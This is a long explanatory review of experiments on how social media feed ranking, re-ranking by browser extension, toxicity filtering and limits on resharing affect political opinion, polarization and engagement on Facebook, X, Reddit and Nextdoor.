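Guess and his co-authors had written in the paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. After the letter appeared, *Science* decided that no correction was warranted, although its editor said, "we care about people citing this paper." Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports that Meta said it had been open with the researchers about what it was doing, and that both Meta and its research partners said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. Neither answer addresses the changing comparison group. Another critique, *Reply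 to González-Bailón and Lazer*, criticizes the project's original papers for not explicitly mentioning the emergency measures.

### Switching X's ranking on

Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment without the platform's permission because any X user in 2023 could switch between the ranked "For you" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each of them to one of the two feeds, and paid them $2.50 to stay on it and complete a second survey about seven weeks later. Of the 6,043 people who finished the first survey, 4,965 finished the second, and 85% of these said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time.

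Before the study, 76% of the participants used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one, so the study contains two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched to the ranked feed with those who stayed. Among the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed, they compared those who switched to the chronological feed with those who stayed.

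People who switched the ranking on became somewhat more conservative in their views on current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. They moved 0.12 SD to the right on an index of all the policy and news questions, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.21. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who switched the ranking on would be more conservative on these questions than a randomly chosen person who left it off about 53.5% of the time.

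Switching the ranking off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. Their index moved slightly to the right, by 0.017 SD, and the published figures imply a plausible range of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. This half of the study had three times as many people as the other, so a leftward shift as large as the rightward one would have been clear. If switching off had simply undone the effect of switching on, chance would produce a mismatch this large between the two halves about 4 times in 1,000.

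Gauthier and colleagues' single index of affective polarization and partisanship moved by less than 0.005 SD in both halves of the experiment, so in this respect the X and Facebook results agree. Someone could come to think worse of the Trump investigations without feeling any colder towards Democrats. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party feeling is too rigid to shift in a few weeks.

The average shift came almost entirely from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The researchers treat this difference as suggestive because they had too few people to test it reliably.

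### What the ranking put in front of people

Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, whichever one they were using. This gave the researchers about 268,000 posts from each feed, which they sorted with a language model.

The ranked feed favoured popular posts. Its median post had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed. It was about 20% more likely than the chronological feed to show a conservative post, and 3% more likely to show a liberal one. Nearly half of the participants were Democrats, and liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one after ranking.

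The biggest change was in whose posts appeared. News organizations' share of posts was 26.7% in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the ranked one, a drop of 58%. Political activists' share rose by 27%, from 21.5% to 27.3%. The ranking raised the shares of liberal and conservative activists by about the same number of percentage points, but the liberal activists' posts don't seem to have moved users' opinions to the left.

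The change in who is speaking may affect norms more than the change in political slant, since activists post to persuade and often to condemn. Gauthier and colleagues measured opinions, so their results can't show whether participants also came to see this style of posting as normal.

### Why switching off might do nothing

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the ranked feed shows people activists they didn't know, and that some people follow them. When those people later turn the ranking off, they would still see the activists' posts because they still follow those accounts.

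Data on whom 2,387 participants followed directly support the first step. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched the ranking on followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched it on were no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. People who switched the ranking off showed no clear change in whom they followed.

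The evidence for the second step is weaker. The researchers used the browser extension to examine what people's chronological feeds contained at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (about 60%) higher for people who had spent seven weeks with the ranking on than for people who had never switched. The two groups did not differ in this way before the experiment. The estimate is based on the few hundred people who ran the extension, and its plausible range is 2.6 to 15.5 points.

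Following can't explain the whole shift in opinion, though. A rise from 8.0% to 11.7% is about ten extra people among those whose accounts the researchers could check. If they alone had produced the average shift of 0.12 SD, each would have had to move by more than 3 SD ($0.124 / 0.037 \approx 3.4$), roughly the distance from the middle of a group to its extreme edge. Most of the change must have come in other ways. The ranked feed showed conservative posts directly to everyone who used it, and people who already followed a few conservative accounts may have added more. So following better explains why an effect would last than how it began.

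The raw averages for all four groups offer another check:

| At the end of the study | Stayed chronological | Switched ranking on | Stayed ranked | Switched ranking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues that Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Calls the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Has no positive view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
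| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The group that stayed on the chronological feed throughout differs from the others. After seven weeks, people who turned the ranking on were at about the same level as those who had used it all along, and people who turned it off had stayed at that level. This is what we would expect if the ranking has a fairly quick effect that then persists. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026), in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, that the effects were small by the usual conventions but had emerged after only seven weeks, whereas people have used ranked feeds for years. However, the table gives little reason to think the effect would have kept growing.

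However, the researchers randomly assigned only who switched feeds, not which feed people started on. The people on the left of the table had changed X's default setting, and those on the right had not. Gauthier and colleagues found that the first group was slightly older and whiter, used X more often, relied on it more for serious news and had more college graduates (63% to 56%). The comparison between switchers and stayers is sound within each half of the study, but the asymmetry comes from comparing the two halves, which contain different kinds of people.

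The researchers tried to deal with this in two ways. They re-weighted each half to match the other's mix of age, education and so on, and the asymmetry remained. They also predicted from people's characteristics who would be likely to choose the chronological feed, and found that those predictions did not explain who reacted to the switch. Both checks work only for traits that the survey measured. The researchers concede that a trait such as a desire for control could lead people both to reject the ranked feed and to react differently to it. For example, people who had avoided the algorithm might be less practised at ignoring what it shows them. Switching it on would then affect them, while switching it off would do little to everyone else, even if the algorithm left no lasting imprint.

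A cleaner test would switch the algorithm on for several weeks and then off again, and measure whether people's opinions drifted back. None of the four groups went through that sequence. For now, the persistence of the follow list is the best-supported explanation, though there is a serious alternative.

### Do the two projects disagree?

Meta's project and the X experiment both found that switching off the ranking for people who are used to it does not detectably change their politics. Only the X experiment also tested switching it on. If the follow-list explanation is right, it would account for the Facebook result too, because the volunteers' friends, groups and pages had built up over years of ranked feeds and stayed in place when the order changed. This possibility makes Meta's result weaker evidence that its ranking is harmless. It doesn't show that the ranking did harm, because Meta's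 project didn't test switching it on.

Ranking may also have had a weaker effect on Facebook all along because its feeds were less political. Political posts made up 13.5% of participants' Facebook feeds in 2020 and close to half of participants' feeds on X in 2023. Re-ordering a feed that is mostly family photos and hobby groups gives activists fewer chances to reach people.

Researchers disagree about why X's ranking leaned to the right. In *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, says that a system built to hold attention will amplify whatever political stories are already prominent, and that summer those were conservative. On that view, the same code could push users to the left in another country or year. Gauthier and colleagues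 say that the effects also depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. Elon Musk had owned X for more than six months by then, but an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before he bought it. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and X could have changed its ranking during those seven weeks without the researchers knowing.

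## Can a feed be re-ranked to reduce hostility, and at what cost?

Turning a ranking algorithm off changes many things at once, so the Facebook experiment couldn't show what would happen if the feed were still ranked but showed less hostility. Other researchers have since built such feeds without a platform's cooperation, by reordering posts in the user's browser.

### Re-ranking without the platform's help

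Researchers can re-rank someone's X feed on a computer with a browser extension, a small program that people add to Chrome or Edge much as they would an ad blocker. When the person opens X, the extension intercepts the posts sent by X's servers before the browser displays them. It sends their text to the researchers' own server, where a language model or a simpler classifier scores each post, and the server returns a new order for the browser to display. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to the method, adds that an extension can also record time spent, clicks, likes and reposts, so researchers can estimate how much engagement the platform would lose under a new ranking.

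Scoring posts takes time, and a slower feed could annoy people or reveal that someone had altered it. Stray and colleagues sent every participant's feed through their server, including the feeds they left unchanged, and returned each one after exactly half a second. With other delays, people waited one or two seconds. The researchers introduced the delay gradually over the first two weeks so that fewer people would remove the extension. Their largest language model was too slow to run while someone waited, so it scored posts in advance, and as the feed loaded, a faster model selected which posts to replace.

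Extensions of this kind have some serious limits. They don't work in phone apps, where most social media use happens. Stray and colleagues accepted people who did as little as 30% of their browsing on a computer, so some participants saw the platform's normal feed most of the time. An extension also changes only the participant's own feed, so their friends keep seeing and posting what they did before, and people who write for a large audience have no new reason to write differently.

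The extension also receives only the posts the platform sends, which on X are the few dozen that X's ranking has already picked. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), which re-ordered feeds to match people's values, notes this limit in its experiment and predicts a larger effect if a platform considered values while gathering the candidate posts. Researchers can add posts from elsewhere, but they have to collect them first.

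Recruiting is also expensive. Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people to find 9,386 who kept the extension for at least a week, and spent over $400,000. They concluded that they had more or less exhausted the consumer market research industry's capacity for a few weeks. People willing to install such an extension and keep it running for months are also unlikely to be typical users.

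### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a browser extension on 1,256 American X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. *Science* published the final version in November 2025, and an earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, describes the design in detail. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. About a third of the political posts met this test, and they made up 10.6% of all the posts people saw.

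The extension did not change the feeds for three days, then changed them for seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for about half of them, who then saw 91% fewer hostile posts than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it moved hostile posts up. The researchers couldn't search all posts on X, so they added hostile posts from other participants' feeds that agreed with the reader's politics. This raised exposure to hostile posts by 23%.

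Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news site that the team took care not to remove any posts because doing so might raise concerns about censorship. Users could still reach the hostile posts if they scrolled far enough. The 91% fall in exposure suggests that they rarely did, so strong demotion had nearly the same effect as removal.

The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer than their control group did (plausible range 0.2 to 4.1). People who had seen more hostile posts rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did (0.2 to 4.8). The two results together are stronger evidence than either alone, which would be weak because both ranges come close to zero. The two experiments had different participants and separate control groups, and if hostile posts had no effect,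 chance would produce two shifts this large in the predicted directions only about 3 times in 10,000. The researchers detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans.

It is less clear how the effect depends on the amount of hostile material. Cutting exposure by 91% and raising it by 23% had effects of about the same size, although the first change was four times as large. Hostile posts from the reader's own side may do more damage than the mixture X would have shown. The increase may also have cooled people's feelings by much less than 2.5 degrees, which the estimate's wide range allows.

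The extension also put short surveys into the feed. People with the calmer feed reported less anger, by 5 points out of 100, and less sadness, by nearly 4. People with the more hostile feed reported more of both, by similar amounts. Neither group felt calmer or more excited than its control group. In the survey after the experiment, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in emotions, but the difference in warmth towards the other party remained. Anger at a post seems to fade quickly but leave people with a slightly colder opinion of the other party. The researchers didn't survey people again later, so nobody knows how long these changes in opinion lasted.

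Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* that the experiment appears to contradict the results of Meta's election project. In the same article, Walter Quattrociocchi suggested that both could be right, because feed changes often have little effect when they alter which side's posts people see, but a measurable effect when they alter how much animosity people see.

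The numbers are consistent with this explanation. The chronological feed in Meta's project removed about 14 uncivil posts in every 1,000, while Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X removed about 97 hostile ones. That is roughly seven times as many, though the two teams defined hostility differently. The X experiment also excluded the quarter of volunteers whose feeds contained very little politics. But it lasted a week, while Meta's project lasted three months.

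### Five rankers for six months

Stray and colleagues tested whether a change in ranking still affects people after months, and whether adding or raising good material helps as much as demoting bad material. They chose three new ranking algorithms through a competition, with help from a panel of academic judges, and added two of their own. They randomly assigned between 1,300 and 1,450 people to each algorithm and left about 2,700 with their normal feeds. The extension altered Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time.

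| Ranker | What it did to the feed | Change in polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Sorted posts and comments by qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Fell, but not significantly |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage down | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that contradict political stereotypes | Fell, but not significantly |
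| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones that both parties should value | Fell, but not significantly |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 SD |

The two "Uprank" rankers only changed the order of posts. On average, they moved each post by about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50. The other three added posts, often from accounts the participants didn't follow. For example, Challenging Stereotypes might show a post about Texas producing more solar power than California, or a prominent conservative praising a Democrat. It also showed people posts they would probably disagree with from sources they usually agreed with.

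Diverse Approval is the closest of the five to bridging-based ranking as its advocates usually describe it. The language model GPT-4o-mini estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post, and the lower estimate became the post's bridging score. For example, a post rated 5 for Democrats and 2 for Republicans has a lower bridging score than a post rated 3 for both (2 versus 3), even though its average is higher (3.5 versus 3). Only posts with a bridging score of at least 3 qualified.

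X's Community Notes, which attaches user-written explanatory notes to misleading posts, relies on the same basic idea as Diverse Approval but uses ratings from real people. Diverse Approval used a model's predictions about two imaginary people, and the team didn't systematically check those predictions. Uprank Bridging uses classifiers to score posts for qualities in the writing that are supposed to help people get along, without estimating who would approve. A compassionate post about abortion could therefore score well even if only one side liked it.

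### Does demoting toxic posts add anything?

The two "Uprank" rankers differ mainly in whether they penalize hostile writing. The second one used this rule:

$$\text{score} = \text{bridging} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{persuasion} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{toxicity}$$

Here "persuasion" covers rhetorical devices such as scapegoating and moral outrage. For example, a moving personal story that ends by calling the other party's voters monsters might score 0.6 for bridging, 0.4 for persuasion and 0.7 for toxicity. A plain, polite question might score 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05. Uprank Bridging would put the story first, but the second ranker would put the question first because it would score the question 0.325 and the story 0.05.

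The designers used their judgement to adjust the classifiers. They dropped a score for nuance after finding that it mostly measured comment length. They also dropped the profanity classifier because it flagged too many constructive posts.

Only the version that demoted hostile writing reduced polarization significantly, but this doesn't show that promoting good posts isn't enough, because Stray and colleagues warn that they could not statistically distinguish the two rankers. Two rankers with the same true effect can produce one result just inside the usual significance threshold and another just outside it. If people's earlier and later answers correlate at 0.9, a comparison of two groups of 1,300 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.05 SD or more, which is larger than the effect of either ranker. The real precision was lower because many participants skipped the later surveys,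 and only 3,739 answered the last one. The experiment is also too imprecise to show that Add News is better than Diverse Approval.

The result for all five rankers combined is more robust, and the researchers had planned that analysis in advance. Across all five, polarization fell by 0.027 SD and the thermometer gap fell by 1.5 degrees. Participants felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Their agreement that most people can be trusted rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no significant change in support for political violence, empathy with the other party, well-being or knowledge of the news. Add News, which its designers had hoped would make people better informed, did not help them tell real headlines from invented ones.

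The polarization result may be due to chance. The researchers had planned to examine ten main outcomes, and if the rankers had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would look significant. All five rankers moved polarization in the same direction, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the researchers compared all five with the same control group. If that group had become slightly more polarized by chance, all five rankers would have appeared to reduce polarization.

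Earlier experiments make it less likely that the new result is a false alarm. Stray and colleagues cite the 2.1-degree effect in the X experiment and a study by the economist Ro'ee Levy, in which Facebook users subscribed to news outlets from the other side and their polarization fell by about 1 degree. The comparison with X makes the new result look slightly stronger than it is. In the X experiment, Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party, whereas the new result of 1.5 degrees also includes cooling towards people's own party, so warmth towards the other side must have risen by less than 1.5.

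An effect this small could still matter if it lasts. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* compares its result with one-off treatments, such as a conversation with an opponent, which reduce polarization by 5.4 degrees on average but soon wear off. A platform can change its ranking for everybody and leave the change in place. The experiment provides some evidence that the effect lasts, since by the final survey in January 2025 the two "Uprank" rankers had been running for about four months and the others for roughly three. The team also expects a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, which an extension can't test.

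### Hiding toxic posts altogether

None of these experiments has yet shown whether people with a calmer feed write calmer posts. Stray and colleagues collected 1.2 million posts and comments by their participants but have not analysed the text. Better evidence comes from the experiment that ProMarket described, which hid toxic posts completely. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements. For half of them, an extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, without telling them when it began. It hid any text that software predicted at least three in ten people would call rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. This removed about 7% of posts, comments and replies and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

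Those people's own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. The extension never hid what participants wrote themselves, so the drop didn't come from the software removing their ruder posts from the data. Participants may have taken their tone from those around them, which would be a change in a norm, or they may just have had fewer insults to answer. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

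Two much larger trials, each following 100,000 people, found no such change. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) describes both, which ran on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours who join under their real names and addresses. The first, in 2022, hid offensive comments that a user had reported. It cut views of such comments by only 12%, mostly because people had already read them by the time somebody complained. The second, which began in late 2023, scored posts as soon as people wrote them and cut views of offensive posts by 95%. Neither filter changed how often people visited, how much they read or how much they posted, including how many offensive posts they wrote.

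The Nextdoor trials were large enough to detect effects of about 0.02 SD, so a likelier explanation for their results is that Nextdoor had little toxicity to remove. In the month before the first trial, the average participant saw about 330 comments, and somebody had reported only about 2 of them as hurtful or harmful. The second trial also used a much higher threshold, hiding posts that scored at least 0.70 for toxicity, whereas the browser experiment hid anything above 0.3. Even removing nearly all the toxicity may barely change a feed's tone when there is so little of it.

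Grüning and Katsaros also describe a study of Facebook comments by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. When Facebook removed a comment and told its author, the author became less likely to write similar ones, but quietly hiding the comment had no detectable effect on the author's behaviour. This fits what is known about injunctive norms, because silently hiding an insult doesn't show its author or other users that anyone disapproves of it.

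*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment on a TikTok-like platform in India that replaced personalized recommendations with random posts. Users shared fewer toxic posts, mainly because they looked at fewer posts of any kind. They also became less likely to share the toxic posts they saw, but this contributed less to the drop. The result is another reason to be cautious about measuring success by the number of toxic posts.

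Hiding toxic posts may also do some harm. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid them for six weeks on Facebook, X and Reddit in an experiment with 664 people. Among participants who had these posts hidden, symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 SD, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Symptoms did not change among participants who had a similar number of random, harmless posts hidden instead, so seeing fewer posts does not by itself explain the harm.

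People with filtered feeds also became lonelier, by 0.34 SD. The researchers suspect that the filter hid what friends and political allies were arguing about. Most of the hidden political posts whose side they could identify came from the reader's own side. The harm was greater for people who saw more posts by ordinary users than by big accounts, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, which is organized around topics more than friendships.

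This experiment was fairly small and its result is surprising. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being with far more people, but their rankers mostly moved or replaced posts and they used a different questionnaire, so the two findings don't directly conflict. If the loneliness finding holds up, a platform would do better to demote a friend's angry post than to remove it from the feed.

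### Does a calmer feed cost the platform?

Stray and colleagues argue that bridging content need not conflict with a business that depends on engagement. Across the five rankers, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Tom Stafford objects that engagement fell on two of the three platforms, despite the headline. Someone who used all three would have spent about 15 fewer seconds a day on them in total, but that small total doesn't help Facebook, because the time gained went to X.

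Facebook's loss of 0.37 minutes a day could also be larger in proportion than it sounds. In the experiment that hid toxic posts, people spent about 14 minutes a day on Facebook in their desktop browser. If the participants in Stray's experiment did the same, that is a fall of about 2.6%, which would matter to a company that earns its money from advertising. The extension couldn't measure time on phones, so nobody knows whether people made up the lost minutes there.

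Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that hiding toxic posts reduced time on Facebook by 1.3 minutes a day, about 9%. People saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook, compared with 6% fewer on Twitter. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on websites that the extension didn't alter, such as Reddit. If only one platform hides toxic posts, it may therefore send some of its users to rivals, and it gets no credit for the calmer posts those users write elsewhere.

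The researchers tested why toxic posts hold attention in a separate experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, though they weren't paid to. They also appeared to want more money to read more posts like a hateful one than like a similar neutral one. People can be drawn into quarrels they would rather not have seen, so some of the time a platform loses by demoting hostility may be time its users didn't want to spend.

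The evidence from X is mixed on whether a calmer feed reduces engagement. Piccardi and colleagues, in the earlier version of their paper, found no significant effect on how often people visited, what they liked or what they reposted. But with about 360 people per group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 standard deviations or more, and every difference they reported in likes and reposts suggested that hostility increases engagement. People with the calmer feed liked 4.2% of posts instead of 5.0% and reposted 0.5% instead of 0.7%, while people with the more hostile feed liked and reposted more. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that, in the published version, people with the calmer feed spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. Yet Stray and colleagues, a few weeks later and with different rankers, found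 that people spent more time on X.

Stray's team says it doesn't know why X differed from the other platforms. Stafford speculates that X's ranking had favoured infuriating posts so heavily that people were glad of a break. If so, simply demoting hostile posts on X in the summer of 2024 should also have raised the time people spent there, but it didn't. The experiments' length may also explain the difference. Stray and colleagues, citing industry experience, say that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so calmer posts might bore people in the first week but bring them back more often later. To test that, researchers would need to run the same ranker for a week in some feeds and for several months in others.

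Most rankers raised the time people spent on X, but Diverse Approval, which picked posts both parties should value, significantly lowered it. Several rankers also worsened people's reported experience. The questionnaire asked whether they had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. Across all five rankers, the score fell by 0.038 SD, more than polarization improved, though the two scales measure different things. Most of the fall came from Add News (0.068 SD) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064 SD). Both added posts from unfamiliar accounts to people's feeds, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed posts they might have wanted.

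The ranker that both promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones had the best results in the experiment. It reduced polarization, raised trust in other people, and had no significant effect on reported experience. But the experiment was too small to show that this ranker is better than the other rankers, and the ranker also appears to have somewhat reduced the time people spent on Facebook.

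Users' ratings are also an imperfect guide to whether a feed is good for them. Jason Burton and colleagues compared several ranking algorithms in a 2026 study described in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users*. Personalized engagement ranking left people with more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any other algorithm, yet they rated its posts as more insightful. But on Bluesky, people preferred the diversified feed to the engagement-ranked one after the 2024 election. People evidently don't always prefer the more hostile feed, but a platform that relies on satisfaction surveys could still choose one that misleads them.

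So far, calmer feeds have not reduced engagement on X with most of Stray's rankers, or on Nextdoor, where the toxicity filter also changed nothing else. On Facebook, both Stray's rankers and the toxicity filter reduced the time people spent on the platform. Members of Stray's team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software that will let people on Bluesky choose feeds like the ones in the experiment. The people who choose them will presumably already want a calmer feed, so their behaviour won't show what an advertising company would lose by giving one to everybody.

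## How much does resharing add, and what happens when it is removed or capped?

Because one reshare can lead to others, a small drop in how often people reshare can remove most of a post's audience or almost none of it, depending on how much of that audience came from reshares.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

Suppose each person who sees a post reshares it with probability $p$, and each reshare wins $k$ new views. One view then leads on average to $R = pk$ more. Researchers call $R$ the reproduction number, a term from the study of epidemics, where it counts the people one patient infects. If $R$ is below 1, each round of views is smaller than the last, and a first audience of $A$ people produces

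$$\text{total views} = A\,(1 + R + R^2 + \dots) = \frac{A}{1-R}$$

If 2% of viewers reshare a post and each reshare brings 40 views, each view leads to an average of 0.8 more ($R$ = 0.8), and 10,000 first views grow to 50,000. The fraction of views that come from reshares equals $R$, or 80% here. A question or delay that makes people 10% less likely to reshare lowers the total to about 35,700. If the platform instead shows each reshare to 25% fewer people, the total falls to 25,000.

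The same measures have little effect on posts that few people reshare. At $R = 0.2$, a 10% cut in resharing reduces views by about 2%.

| $R$ | Views from 10,000 first views | After a 10% cut in $p$ | After a 25% cut in $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12,500 | 12,200 (−2%) | 11,800 (−6%) |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 18,200 (−9%) | 16,000 (−20%) |
| 0.8 | 50,000 | 35,700 (−29%) | 25,000 (−50%) |
| 0.95 | 200,000 | 69,000 (−66%) | 34,800 (−83%) |

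The calculation is the same for true, false, kind and cruel posts, but a rule that ignores content can still change the mix of what people see. Suppose an insulting repost has an $R$ of 0.8, a photo with a description has an $R$ of 0.5, and each starts with 10,000 views. The insult gets 71% of their combined views. A 25% cut in $k$ would lower that to 61%, and removing resharing would lower it to 50%. If people reshared the kinder post more, as they might with an appeal to find a missing child, the cut would reduce its views more.

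### What the sum leaves out

The formula gives an average, and individual posts vary widely around it. If a post has 50 first viewers and each has a 2% chance of resharing it, there is a 36% chance that nobody does, while a few posts, by chance, get far more than the average of 250 views. The formula also assumes that $p$ and $k$ are the same for everyone and in every round. Researchers have often used this kind of model, called a branching process, to predict cascade size. But most who model online discussions have had to modify the classical version to fit their data, according to *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter* (2020).

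A platform whose ranking treats reshares as a sign of quality will show a post to fewer people when fewer viewers reshare it. If a 10% cut in $p$ also lowers $k$ by 10%, the 50,000 views fall to about 28,400 instead of 35,700.

*Empirical Evaluation of Link Deletion Methods for Limiting Information Diffusion* (2026) found that most retweet cascades start from more than one source, which makes them hard to shrink by cutting connections between users. The formula still works if $A$ includes the first audience of every source, but a platform that interrupts one chain leaves the others running.

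When $R$ is 1 or more, the sum has no finite total. A real post then keeps spreading until it runs out of new people to reach or people lose interest. *Information Cascades in Feed-based Networks of Users with Limited Attention* (2015) reports "branching factors" above 1 for four Twitter hashtags, from 1.1 for #bestbuds to 12.1 for #GoHawks, the slogan of an American football team. But these figures are the number of copies of a message divided by the number of users it could have reached, so they mostly measure how many copies each user got rather than how fast the message reached new people.

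The formula counts every view equally, but repeat copies may matter more for norms because people often need to see several others do something before they copy it. A fan who sees twelve retweets of one team slogan probably learns more about what other fans do than a fan who sees one.

### Which posts depend on reshares

The best data on real cascades come from the 2020 election project that Meta ran with outside academics. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) traced about a billion posts that American adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. The 1.2% of posts that drew at least 100 reshares received 54.5% of the views. Most of these larger cascades, the only ones the researchers could examine in detail, went fewer than five steps from the original post.

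An account's first audience depends partly on Facebook's rules. In 2020 a person could have at most 5,000 friends, and the typical American user had 273. Pages, which celebrities, politicians and companies use, had no follower limit and averaged about 18,000 followers. Among posts with at least 100 reshares, 24.4% of those from Pages reached 100,000 views, compared with 8.2% of those from individual users.

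Fact-checkers rated about 114,000 of the heavily reshared posts false, and individual users started 89% of them. Compared with other posts that had the same number of reshares, the false posts went further from their source, but they picked up fewer reshares at each step and grew more slowly. By contrast, an influential 2018 study of Twitter found that false stories spread faster than true ones.

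González-Bailón and colleagues suggest that Facebook's own rules caused much of this pattern. A Page with two posts rated false within 90 days, or a Group with three, lost visibility, but in 2020 users who repeatedly shared false posts did not face the same penalty. False posts therefore spread most easily through chains of friends. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether false posts still travelled in long chains after Facebook extended the penalty to users in 2021.

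The more a post relies on being passed from friend to friend, the more it loses when people reshare less. For example, a Page with 40,000 first views reaches 100,000 total views if $R$ is 0.6, and a 10% cut in resharing lowers that total to about 87,000. A user with 250 first views needs an $R$ of 0.9975 to reach 100,000, and the same cut lowers the total to about 2,400. Real users seldom reach 100,000 views through such a steady chain, since a large account usually picks the post up on the way.

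Such a measure helps only if the people doing the resharing respond to it. González-Bailón and colleagues estimate that about 1% of users accounted for most reshares of posts rated false. A prompt that made only the other 99% more careful would not affect most of that resharing.

The researchers also found that heavily reshared false posts became about 90% rarer between July and the start of December, compared with about 30% for heavily reshared posts in general. Views of the false posts fell from around 50 million a day to almost none just before the election. They jumped the day after, fell during November, and rose again in December as Meta withdrew its emergency election measures, which included a "virality circuit breaker" to slow fast-spreading falsehoods.

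The timing suggests that Meta can suppress cascades when it chooses to. But the decline began in July, well before the main emergency measures in October, and Meta didn't give the academics the details they requested. González-Bailón and colleagues think moderation probably became stricter through the summer. They can't rule out that people also posted fewer false claims, or that fact-checkers caught a smaller share of them.

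### Outsiders who did the spreading

People who run fake accounts also benefit when others reshare their posts. Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, studied 49 networks that Meta had removed for hiding who was behind them. Some had political aims, and others used politics to make money. Together they reached at least 37 million American adults on Facebook, about 15% of its active users there. Three of the networks accounted for nearly 80% of that reach.

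The network with the widest reach belonged to Rally Forge, a marketing firm working for the conservative organization Turning Point USA. Its fake profiles posed as Americans of many ages and political views. They reached 1.3 million people directly, while reshares by users outside the network reached 13 million. Some people saw the posts both ways, so the total was 13.4 million, about nine in ten of whom saw the posts only through outsiders' reshares.

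Other networks relied less on outsiders. A group in Kosovo, using a hijacked comedy Page and six fake accounts, reached about 3.6 million people directly and 7.7 million through outsiders' reshares. Many networks barely spread, and eight reached fewer than 1,000 people on Facebook.

Only 5.67% of the Facebook users who saw posts from any of the networks reshared one. The average viewer saw nearly five posts, so the chance of a reshare per view was lower: about 1.2% if each of those people reshared only once, and higher if some reshared several times. A deceptive post can therefore spread even when most viewers ignore it.

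These networks falsified the evidence people use to judge what others think. A Rally Forge post looked like one citizen's opinion. When a user's friend reshared it, the friend's approval was genuine, although the account that wrote the post was fake. Fake accounts can therefore gain real supporters, and other users are right to count those supporters as real.

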